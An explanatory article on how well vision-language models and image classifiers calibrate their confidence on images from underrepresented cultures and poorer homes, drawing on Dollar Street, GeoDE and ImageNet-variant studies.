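# How confident vision-language models are about images from unfamiliar cultures

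## What confidence and calibration mean for a model reading an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input. People use VLMs to sort photographs, caption them and answer questions about them. The models learn largely from images and captions on the web, where some countries and traditions appear far more often than others, and they tend to be less accurate on images from places that appear less often. Researchers have documented this loss of accuracy more thoroughly than any change in the models' confidence, which might fall along with accuracy or stay the same.

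Suppose a user uploads a photograph of Huobajie, the torch festival of the Yi people in China, and asks a chat model to name the event. The model answers "Guy Fawkes Night", the British bonfire celebration, and adds that it is 95% sure. The naming error is realistic. In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025) showed nine VLMs 77 photographs of fires, some from festivals and some from emergencies. The models correctly named Burning Man, the American desert festival, in 60% to 100% of its photographs. The paper's accuracy tables give every model 0% on Huobajie, although it also prints one GPT-4o answer that gets the festival right. One of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, tended to answer Guy Fawkes Night or Burning Man when it was wrong. The 95% is invented, because Yu and colleagues did not measure confidence. Such a number matters to the user because, as *MSQA*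 (2026), a text-only test of local knowledge, points out, people could discount unreliable answers if models reliably signalled their uncertainty on culturally unfamiliar questions.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, does not write answers. It matches an image to the closest of several texts. As *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes the procedure, one network turns the image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and a second network does the same for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a bonfire". The model computes the cosine similarity between the image and each label, multiplies it by a scale factor, and applies the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023)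 writes the scale factor as 100, which gives

$$z_c = 100\,\cos(\text{image},\ \text{label}_c), \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model's answer is the label with the largest $p_c$. That $p_c$ is the model's internal confidence, a probability that a researcher reads from the model's outputs.

Two features of this formula matter for unfamiliar images. The factor of 100 turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. If two labels have similarities of 0.28 and 0.25, their scores are 28 and 25, and the softmax gives the closer label about 95%. The probabilities also cover only the labels on the list. If a photo shows Huobajie but the list doesn't include it, wrong labels such as Burning Man and Guy Fawkes Night share the full 100%.

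The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design for a chat VLM, which has three parts. A vision encoder extracts features from the image, a small network (the "merger") compresses each 2×2 block of features into one visual token, and a large language model processes the visual tokens together with the question. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of the answer token is therefore another kind of internal confidence. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) measured it directly by forcing Qwen3-VL-8B to reply with a single YES or NO and recording the probability of that token. Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers, because the researcher has to combine many token probabilities and because a correct answer's probability can be split among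 several wordings, such as three accepted spellings of a festival's name.

Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes to express how sure it is. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that it has become important because many commercial models return only text, so outsiders cannot see the token probabilities. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a test of naming things in pictures, asks for a best guess and then adds "please provide a confidence score (0-100%)". The model generates this score like any other text, so it need not match the token probabilities of the answer.

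A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or writing that it does not know. Zhou and colleagues count "I don't know" as unattempted, but they count a hedged guess as wrong if it is incorrect. For factual questions, Xuan and colleagues calculate calibration only on those the model attempts, so a model that abstains on the images it is least sure about can score as better calibrated than one that guesses at all of them.

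### Calibration and how to measure it

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. On all the days for which the forecast gave a 70% chance of rain, it should have rained on 70% of them. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, count dozens of competing refinements and conclude that there seems to be no single right definition. Work on image models mostly follows Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

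$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right.

The simplest summary of a departure from this is the confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy on a set of images. A positive gap means overconfidence. But errors in opposite directions can cancel in a mean, so most papers report expected calibration error (ECE) instead. The researcher sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence (usually 10 or 15 bins), takes the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages these differences with weights for bin size:

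$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. ECE is never smaller than the absolute confidence gap, and the two are equal when the model is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin.

ECE measures how far confidence is from accuracy but not whether it is too high or too low, so a high ECE can be mistaken for overconfidence. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.431 for SmolVLM2-500M, a very small VLM, on questions about the COCO photo collection. The model was underconfident, since it was right 92.2% of the time with confidences mostly between 0.37 and 0.63. ECE also depends on which confidence measure is used. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), three measures for the same model (Gemma3-4B-IT) on the same test of general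 knowledge about pictures gave ECEs of 0.349, 0.416 and 0.450, so comparing ECEs across papers that use different measures gives only weak evidence about which model is better calibrated.

Some papers also report the slope of accuracy against confidence. When each bin's accuracy is plotted against its confidence, a calibrated model gives a line with slope 1, and a model whose confidence carries no information gives a flat line. Zhou and colleagues report a "weighted average slope" and treat values well below 1 as a sign of overconfidence. That reading would be wrong for an ordinary fitted slope, since a model that is 20 points overconfident at every level still has a slope of 1. Their figures look more like accuracy divided by confidence, which is the slope of a line through the origin. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct has an accuracy of 23.5% and an ECE of 69.0 points, so its mean confidence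 is somewhere near 92.5%. Dividing 23.5 by 92.5 gives 0.25, and the reported slope is 0.252. If the measure is this ratio, it shows how inflated the confidence is but not whether confidence rises and falls with accuracy.

### The level of confidence and its power to rank

Calibration concerns the level of confidence. Whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones is a separate property, usually measured by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the two properties are separate, *VL-Calibration* (2026), which trains VLMs to state better confidence, reports accuracy, AUROC and ECE in separate columns.

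A model can rank its answers perfectly by confidence and still be badly calibrated. If a model gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, anyone who knew to set a threshold at 97% could filter out all its mistakes. But on images where it is right 60% of the time, its mean confidence is 97.4%, so it is overconfident by 37.4 points. A user who reads these scores as probabilities of being right gets no useful warning.

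Temperature scaling, the standard repair, works on the level. Guo and colleagues proposed it as a calibration method after finding that the deeper image classifiers of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident. It divides all of a model's raw scores $z$ by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The researcher fits $T$ on a held-out set of labelled examples. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a $T$ below 1 makes them more extreme. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, scaling with a single $T$ cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. Nearly a decade later, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls it the simplest and most effective method of its type. Dividing every score by the same number never changes which label scores highest,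 so accuracy stays the same. A model that mistakes Huobajie for Guy Fawkes Night will still make that mistake, though a $T$ above 1 will lower its confidence in the answer.

Guo and colleagues also assume that the images used to fit $T$ and the test images come from the same distribution. Photographs from a place that is scarce in the fitting set break this assumption. This is distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained or calibrated on and those it is used on. Researchers have tested whether one temperature still works under such a shift, both on CLIP and, region by region, on satellite images. *RegioZH* (2026), a text-only test of regional varieties of Chinese, offers a hint. Raising the temperature of the language model GLM lowered ECE in all regions without changing accuracy, but how hard the model was to calibrate depended strongly on the region.

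### Two regions

Suppose three models take a test with equal numbers of images from region A, which is common in the training data, and region B, which is rare. Each model's accuracy is 80% on A and 60% on B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a larger gap on *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a set of questions about everyday life in different countries, scoring 95.26% on picture questions about China and 67.38% on those about Algeria.

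| Model | Mean confidence, A | Mean confidence, B | Confidence gap, A | Confidence gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high | 85% | 83% | +5 | +23 |
| Falls with accuracy | 85% | 65% | +5 | +5 |
| 70% everywhere | 70% | 70% | −10 | +10 |

The model whose confidence stays high is 20 points less accurate in region B than in region A, but only 2 points less confident. A user in region B sees almost the same confidence as a user in region A but gets twice as many wrong answers. The model whose confidence falls with accuracy is also overconfident, but by the same 5 points in both regions, so subtracting 5 points from its confidence everywhere would make its average confidence match its accuracy in each region.

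A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on pooled images and still be miscalibrated within each region. Suppose a model is right on 80% of images from region A and 60% from region B, and reports 70% confidence for every image. If each region supplies half the images, pooled accuracy is also 70%. All the answers fall in one bin, so the pooled ECE is zero, but the model is 10 points underconfident in A and 10 points overconfident in B. With an uneven mix, the error is larger in the region with fewer images. If 900 images come from A and 100 from B, pooled accuracy is 78%, and a model that reports 78% for every image again has a pooled ECE of zero, but it is 2 points underconfident in A and 18 points overconfident in B.

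### Calibration within groups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard that rules this out. Their multicalibration requires (approximate) calibration inside every group $g$ of a chosen collection. Applied to right and wrong answers, the exact version is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{image} \in g) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and every } g$$

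The groups may overlap. One photograph can belong to "Peru", "festivals" and "night scenes", and the condition has to hold for each group. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a language model's confidence score can be perfectly calibrated overall while being overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states.

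This also happens in measured data. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined a text model's answers on computer security that had received confidence scores of 70–80%. Overall, these scores seemed well calibrated, with mean confidence of 76.1% and accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model had compared several plausible answers in its written reasoning and 90.6% when it had not, even though mean confidence was about 76% in both groups.

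The groups must be identifiable in advance. In one condition, *Seeing Is Not Sharing* found that Qwen3-VL-8B had a pooled ECE of 0.174, but an ECE of 0.094 on questions whose correct answer was yes and 0.403 on those whose correct answer was no. This split reflects the model's lean towards yes, but nobody can sort questions by their correct answers beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore ask for calibration only on groups that can be recognised from the available data. Region qualifies when a photograph comes with a location or its content reveals where it was taken.

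A table of mean confidence and accuracy by region checks only whether the confidence gap in each region is near zero, which is a weaker condition than multicalibration. Full multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy at each confidence level within each region, and splitting the images that finely soon leaves too few in each cell. Even a multicalibrated model may not give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Suppose a model gives every image in region A 80% confidence and every image in region B 60%, and its accuracy in each region matches. It is multicalibrated for those two groups. With equal numbers of images, its pooled AUROC is about 0.62, but only because confidence differs between the regions. Within either region AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers about a Peruvian festival to doubt.

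### When ECE only repeats the accuracy figure

If a model gives every answer the same confidence $c$, all answers fall in one bin and ECE is simply $|c - \text{accuracy}|$. As long as $c$ is above accuracy, each point of accuracy lost adds one point of ECE. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reports a close example, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B put all 2,000 of its answers in the top confidence bin on two tests. On the COCO questions, its accuracy was 91.1% and its ECE was 0.087. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, its accuracy was 55.6%, its mean confidence was 0.999 and its ECE was 0.443. Accuracy was therefore 35.5 points lower on VQAv2 than on COCO, and ECE was 35.6 points higher.

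A higher expected calibration error (ECE) in some region may reflect only lower accuracy there. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.96 between ECE and accuracy across models, and relied mainly on calibration plots because ECE added so little. The best evidence on whether confidence falls with accuracy is a comparison of mean confidence and accuracy in each region. If mean confidence isn't available, an ECE that rises by clearly less than accuracy drops also suggests that confidence fell. If an overconfident model's confidence doesn't change at all, its ECE should rise by as much as its accuracy drops.

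### What "culturally unfamiliar" can mean

An image can be unfamiliar in at least three ways, and there is no reason to expect them to affect a model's confidence in the same way.

The object itself may be rare in the training data. *When Tom Eats Kimchi* (2025) includes an example in its grading instructions about a dish of pork offal skewers from Myanmar, where people call it Dote Htoe. The example answer gets the country right but calls the dish E Kya Kway, which is a fried dough stick. A single confidence figure for that answer would be hard to interpret because it would cover both the correct country and the wrong name.

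A common object may also appear in an uncommon form. A stove may be a steel range or a clay hearth on the floor. The model has the right word available but may fail to connect it with the picture.

An object can also be easy to recognise but have a local meaning. Yu and colleagues chose fire because it can signal a celebration, a ritual or an emergency. One Qwen2.5-VL model labelled a wildfire as Guy Fawkes Night, though they acknowledge that the prompt invited the mistake by asking for "the cultural event or tradition" in the image. Food is a milder case. GPT-5.1 scored 96.6% on the standard dish questions in *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), but the benchmark has a separate task for assigning a dish to a regional cuisine, because that takes knowledge of seasoning and technique that the photograph does not show.

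Most tests use a geodiverse benchmark, a set of images from many countries with a place label on each, and compare results by region. Region is an imperfect stand-in for unfamiliarity, since a photograph from Lagos may show a football and one from Paris may show a Senegalese wedding. Country labels are also too coarse. *IndicVisionBench* (2025) compared images from different Indian states and found that content from Odia culture was consistently difficult for all models, which a single score for India would hide. Labels can also overlap. CVQA, a widely used set of questions about cultural images, sorts its images into 39 country–language pairs, and *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) had to merge several of them because they shared a country or a language. Some images belong to more than one place. In *World in a Frame* (2025), which mixes foods and settings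 from different cultures, Gemini-2.5-Pro identified the country of a single food 45.7% of the time, and 28.6% in one of the mixed settings.

Zhou and colleagues used a different stand-in, the frequency of an entity's name in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a large collection of web images and captions. The entities that models failed to name were generally rarer. Frequency is probably closer than region to what a model had a chance to learn, but it doesn't separate familiar stoves from unfamiliar ones, because the word "stove" covers both.

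## Household objects photographed in richer and poorer homes

Household photographs test whether a model can recognize everyday objects in uncommon forms, such as a clay hearth used as a stove. Researchers have studied such photographs since 2019, mainly with two geographically diverse benchmarks, Dollar Street and GeoDE. They have measured models' accuracy in detail but have hardly measured their confidence.

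### Two collections of photographs

Dollar Street is a collection of 38,479 images of everyday things, such as toothbrushes, beds and stoves, that professional and volunteer photographers took in people's homes in 63 countries. Each image comes with the country and the household's income. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, explain that the project bases the income figure on what the household reports, which it converts into monthly consumption per adult in US dollars and adjusts for local prices. The figures range from about $27 to $19,671 a month.

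Region and income overlap heavily in Dollar Street. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) counted its images by region and income in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*. Of the 3,864 African images, 2,141 came from low-income homes, while none of the 2,898 European images did. Comparing Africa with Europe therefore also means comparing poorer homes with richer ones.

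For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 kinds of object in six regions, collecting 61,940 images spread roughly evenly over regions and objects. The researchers asked for a single, unobstructed object in good light, filling at least a quarter of the picture. GeoDE sorts its images by region but not by income. Three or four countries supply most of each region's images, so "Africa" mostly means Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa.

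Scoring is complicated because a model may use a different word from the label. Some researchers ask people to judge each answer. Studies of CLIP usually give the model Dollar Street's class names to choose from. Many other classifiers can answer only from a fixed list, typically the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, so researchers have to map those labels to Dollar Street's. Several studies also use top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses.

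### Accuracy by income and region

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) is an early test of six object-recognition systems on a smaller version of Dollar Street, with 20,455 images in 117 classes. Five of the systems were commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and the sixth was a classifier trained only on public data. Annotators in the United States judged whether any of a system's top five labels for each photograph matched the correct one. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those above $3,500, and about 15 points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. One photograph shows soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month. All six systems labelled it as food, and their more specific guesses included cheese, burger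 and spam.

To separate the effect of income from that of country, DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the 2,221 images from India. Accuracy still rose with income, but this check doesn't show how much country matters at a given income.

CLIP, which came out two years later, had the same weakness. Gustafson and colleagues used it to classify images by the Dollar Street class names and found that its top-5 accuracy was 25.7 points lower for photographs from low-income homes than for those from high-income ones. Nwatu and colleagues split the images by income into four groups of about equal size and measured recall and the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between an image and its correct label. To measure recall, if Dollar Street has $N$ photographs of toilet paper, they took the $N$ images in the whole collection that CLIP scored highest for "toilet paper" and checked how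 many of the toilet paper photographs were among them.

| Income group | Monthly income | Average CLIP score | "Toilet paper" images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | $27–$195 | 0.233 | 7.3% |
| Lower middle | $195–$685 | 0.250 | 36.7% |
| Upper middle | $694–$1,998 | 0.257 | 69.9% |
| Richest | $2,001–$19,671 | 0.256 | 86.5% |

Toilet paper is one of the worst cases, but 137 of the 199 topics with images from all four income groups showed a similar trend. Two larger versions of CLIP also had their lowest average scores in the poorest group. The average score rises with income only up to the middle of the income range.

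GeoDE shows a smaller gap. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested CLIP and a classifier that they had trained on ImageNet photographs of the same objects.

| Region | CLIP | ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 85.8% | 69.9% |
| Americas | 84.4% | 68.6% |
| West Asia | 84.0% | 69.4% |
| Southeast Asia | 81.9% | 67.3% |
| East Asia | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| Africa | 78.7% | 62.7% |

Both models were just over 7 points less accurate in Africa than in Europe. Regional differences were much larger for some objects. CLIP recognised over 88% of fences in Europe but only 60% in Africa and 59% in Southeast Asia, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia. To test whether chance could explain such differences, Ramaswamy and colleagues shuffled the images into six random "regions" 500 times. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in the best or worst real region fell outside the range that shuffling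 produced in 95% of cases. This was still true of 21 objects under a stricter threshold that allowed for testing 40 objects at once.

### Newer models

Better models have not reliably closed the gap on Dollar Street. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) compared 98 models, from early image classifiers to large versions of CLIP. For ResNets, a family of classifiers from the 2010s, accuracy was on average 14.5 points lower in Africa than in Europe on Dollar Street and 5.0 points lower on GeoDE. For the best CLIP model, the gaps were 17.0 and 6.5 points. Across all the models, the Dollar Street gap more than tripled between the weakest and the strongest, because accuracy in Europe improved almost twice as fast as in Africa. Some of that growth is unsurprising, since a model that gets few images right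 anywhere can't have a large gap. Even so, a higher average accuracy is little evidence of how well a model recognizes objects in African homes.

Training on more representative images did help. Richards and colleagues took a classifier with a gap of 17.1 points and retrained only its last layer, which turns visual features into labels, on Dollar Street photographs. The gap on other Dollar Street images fell to 5.5 points. On GeoDE, which the retraining had not used, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points. The classifier's existing features must therefore have held much of the information needed to recognise these objects.

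The difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks has since grown. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), the largest models had error rates of roughly 44% to 50% on Dollar Street and 3% to 6% on GeoDE. CLIP's average error on GeoDE in 2023 was about 17%, with a 7-point gap between Europe and Africa. If that gap has shrunk in proportion to the average error, an average error of 3.3% would mean a gap of about 1.4 points, so GeoDE may be close to solved.

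The most recent results by income come from *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026), which tested 27 ImageNet classifiers on 1,600 Dollar Street images. The paper mainly studies a score that predicts how well a classifier will handle new kinds of images, based on how similar its outputs are for two photographs of the same class. Classifiers with higher scores were more accurate on images from both richer and poorer homes, but they tended to have a larger accuracy gap between the two in percentage points (a rank correlation of 0.75). The relative gap showed no significant trend. These results fit Richards and colleagues' finding that accuracy improves for all homes but improves more for richer ones.

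The incomes in that test, however, ranged only from $210 to $1,841 a month. That range falls within the two middle groups in the table above, so the test left out the homes where CLIP did worst. Mahbub and Biswas also tested only classifiers with fixed label lists, and Richards and colleagues did their work before most of today's chat VLMs existed. This evidence doesn't show whether chat VLMs have a smaller income gap.

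### Texture, occlusion and dim light

Gustafson and colleagues tried to find out what makes the photographs from poorer homes difficult. For each class, they picked three typical images, and annotators marked how every other image differed from these, choosing from 16 factors such as colour, pose, shape and background. Most factors were about equally common at all income levels. The exception was texture, which annotators marked as distinctive in 10.2% of images from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes.

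The next step was to compare how often each factor appeared among CLIP's errors with how often it appeared overall:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{P(\text{factor} \mid \text{error}) - P(\text{factor})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

In low-income homes, texture was a factor 2.7 times as often among the errors as among all the images. The figure was 2.2 times for occlusion (something blocking part of the object) and 1.9 times for darker lighting. In high-income homes, errors were mostly associated with objects that looked small in the picture. Image resolution explained almost none of the errors, and the same was true of the number of training images per class for the models trained on ImageNet.

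These are associations, and the method is partly circular. The "typical" images were mostly those that another classifier had got right with the highest confidence, so the factors partly describe how much a photograph differs from images that a classifier already labels correctly and confidently. A small experiment gives some evidence that texture contributes to the errors. A ResNet trained to rely less on texture was right on 29.3% of the low-income images with distinctive texture, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary ResNet, but most of the errors remained.

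The findings may also help explain why GeoDE is easier. Its instructions required good light and an unobstructed view, which removes two of the three factors that were associated with errors in poor homes.

### Pots that count as refrigerators

Some of these errors may be reasonable answers. DeVries and colleagues noticed that Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its use. In low-income homes, a "refrigerator" may be a pot or pan that keeps things cool. Nwatu and colleagues found images of grass, leaves, newspaper and water labelled "toilet paper". Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* that about 30% of the "shower" images from Asia showed a bucket or basin, compared with under 5% of those from Europe. A model that answers "cooking pot" with 95% confidence for a pot labelled "refrigerator"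 counts as confidently wrong, although most people would accept its answer.

Gustafson and colleagues found that local people rejected disputed labels about as often as outsiders did, which suggests that the disputes do not arise simply because outsiders misunderstand local usage. Their annotators disputed the labels of 2,476 images, 18.1% of those they examined. A second group, from several continents, then reviewed the disputed images. People from the region where the photograph was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and people from elsewhere 46.8%. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that regional differences in perception are not a major source of variation. Multiplying 18.1% by a rejection rate of just under half suggests that about 9% of the labels are doubtful. "Toilet paper" and "refrigerators" were the two most disputed classes, so if the doubtful labels are concentrated in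 poor homes, they could account for a good part of the income gap.

Doubtful labels could widen the gap between Africa and Europe as models improve. If a tenth of the African images have labels that no sensible viewer would give, accuracy in Africa can't rise much above 90%, however good the model is, while accuracy in Europe can keep rising. Retraining on Dollar Street would narrow such a gap partly by getting the model to follow the collection's naming conventions. The gap also depends on how Dollar Street's classes are matched to the classifier's labels. Hall and colleagues found that the same classifier had a larger disadvantage in Africa when they used ImageNet's list of 1,000 labels than when they used a list of about 22,000. Richards and colleagues used the shorter list, which may have inflated the gaps they measured.

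Labels probably don't explain the whole gap. The Nepalese soap was soap, so "cheese" was a wrong answer. GeoDE is a useful check because workers received the name of an object and went to find one, and staff then checked the photographs. Its regional gap is smaller than Dollar Street's, but CLIP still missed far more fences in Africa than in Europe. Retraining on Dollar Street also narrowed the gap on GeoDE, which learning Dollar Street's odd labels alone would not have done. But GeoDE also has a definition problem. Workers sent in too few photographs of stoves until Ramaswamy and colleagues defined a stove as an electric, gas or induction cooking surface. Read literally, that definition excludes wood and charcoal stoves, which are some of the least familiar ones.

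### Confidence on these photographs

A brief search found no study that reports confidence or calibration by income or region on Dollar Street or GeoDE. According to DeVries and colleagues, a 2017 analysis by Shankar and colleagues suggests that a classifier's confidence may vary, for certain classes, with where the photograph was taken. That analysis concerns older classifiers and doesn't show whether confidence falls as far as accuracy. Mahbub and Biswas came close to measuring this. They fitted a temperature for each classifier on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, but they used the rescaled outputs to rank classifiers and did not report confidence by income.

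The CLIP scores in Nwatu and colleagues' table measure how well an image matches its correct label. They fall from 0.256 in the richest homes to 0.233 in the poorest. This drop does not by itself show that CLIP is less confident about images from poorer homes, because its confidence depends on the differences between an image's similarities to the possible labels. If an image's similarity to every label drops by 0.02, CLIP's probabilities do not change. CLIP can even become more confident as the score falls. Suppose a photograph of newspaper in a bathroom, correctly labelled "toilet paper", has a similarity of 0.23 to that label and 0.28 to "newspaper". With only those two labels to choose from, CLIP would answer "newspaper" with over 99% confidence.

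Measuring the confidence gap would take little extra work, since CLIP produces a probability for every label and researchers already use average confidence to estimate accuracy on altered versions of ImageNet. They would have to compare top-5 accuracy with the sum of the five largest probabilities, because comparing it with the probability of the first guess alone would make a model look underconfident.

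Doubtful labels would push the result in the other direction. Suppose a model correctly names what is in the picture 80% of the time, in rich and poor homes alike, and its average confidence is also 80%. Now suppose 15% of the images from poor homes have labels like "refrigerator" for a pot, and the model never gives those labels. Its measured accuracy in poor homes would be 80% of the remaining 85%, or 68%. It would appear overconfident by 12 points there, even though its confidence matches how often it recognises what is in the picture. Researchers could separate the two effects by scoring every answer twice, once against the label and once against what a person from the area says the photograph shows.

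## CLIP and other classifiers on altered versions of ImageNet

Studies using altered versions of ImageNet measure confidence as well as accuracy, whereas the studies of household photographs measured only accuracy. Researchers usually calibrate a model on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then test it on sketches, artworks, new photographs or unusually difficult ones. The results show how far confidence falls when accuracy falls, but the test sets do not sort images by culture, so applying the results to unfamiliar cultures requires a further inference.

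### The test sets

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and its validation set consists of photographs held back from training. The altered versions keep all or some of the same classes:

- ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs, which researchers collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, such as paintings and cartoons, of 200 classes.
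- ImageNet-A contains unedited photographs of 200 classes, which its makers chose because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong.
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust contains video frames from 30 classes.
- ObjectNet contains household objects in unusual positions and settings.

ImageNet-C is different because software generates it, by adding noise, blur, fog and similar damage to ordinary photographs.

### Predicting accuracy from confidence

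Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tried to predict a classifier's accuracy on images that nobody had labelled. A hospital might want such a prediction before using an X-ray classifier that was trained elsewhere. The simplest method is to take the classifier's average confidence (AC) on the new images $T$:

$$\text{AC}_T = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \max_k p_k(x)$$

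Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $k$ for image $x$. If the classifier is calibrated on $T$, its average confidence equals its accuracy. If not, the error from using average confidence to predict accuracy is the confidence gap.

Many classifiers are already overconfident on ordinary images, and the difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for this. It compares the new images with a labelled set of ordinary ones, $B$:

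$$\text{DoC} = \text{AC}_B - \text{AC}_T, \qquad \text{predicted accuracy on } T = \text{accuracy on } B - \text{DoC}$$

This subtraction assumes that accuracy falls by as many points as confidence does. Its error equals the change in the confidence gap between $B$ and $T$. A refined version allows accuracy to fall faster than confidence. Guillory and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence on ImageNet-C, where they had the labels, and fitted a linear regression for each classifier that predicts the drop in accuracy from the drop in confidence.

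Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy and 85% average confidence on ordinary photographs. On sketches, its average confidence is 69% and its accuracy is 55%, but the researcher doesn't know the accuracy and has to estimate it. Using average confidence as the estimate gives 69%, which is 14 points too high. The difference of confidences (DoC) is 16 points, and subtracting it from the 80% accuracy on photographs gives 64%, which is 9 points too high. If accuracy on ImageNet-C fell by 1.5 points for every point that confidence fell, the regression predicts a drop of 24 points, to 56%.

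Guillory and colleagues tested 12 ImageNet classifiers on six natural test sets (three versions of ImageNet-V2, plus Vid-Robust, Sketch and R) and, separately, on ImageNet-A. The table gives the mean error in percentage points.

| Prediction method | Six natural sets | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy stays the same | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| DoC, plain subtraction | 7.2 | 47.4 |
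| DoC, regression fitted on ImageNet-C | 5.0 | 38.9 |

On the six natural sets, accuracy fell by about 23 points and the confidence gap grew by about 7, so confidence fell by roughly 16 points, or 70% of the drop in accuracy. Subtraction therefore did better than assuming that accuracy stays the same, which would have been its prediction if confidence had not changed and the DoC had been zero. It still had some error because confidence fell less than accuracy, and nearly all the errors were overestimates of accuracy.

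On ImageNet-A, confidence fell by only about 39 points while accuracy fell by 86.5. Accuracy averaged at most 13.5%, yet confidence averaged at least 47%. This is probably partly because the images were chosen because a classifier got them wrong, which forces accuracy down but doesn't necessarily lower confidence.

How much accuracy falls for a given drop in confidence also depends on the kind of shift. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the regression on the natural sets instead of ImageNet-C, its error on ImageNet-A fell from 38.9 to 29.3 points. For two kinds of blur, the regression predicted accuracy less well than average confidence alone did. To predict accuracy on photographs from a new region, it would therefore be better to fit the regression on labelled photographs from other regions than on blurred copies of familiar photographs.

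### Zero-shot CLIP

These 12 classifiers learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs. CLIP can classify the same images "zero-shot", meaning without training on ImageNet's labels. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for a mid-sized version of OpenAI's CLIP, without temperature scaling.

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE |
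|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.9% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.8% | 8.3% |

The comparison between ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch is the most useful because both have 1,000 classes. CLIP's accuracy is 20.6 points lower on the sketches, but its ECE is only 2.9 points higher. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so CLIP's mean confidence must have been between 64.7% and 68.7% on the photographs and between 41.2% and 51.0% on the sketches, a drop of at least 13.8 points. If confidence had stayed the same, the ECE on the sketches would have been at least 18.6%.

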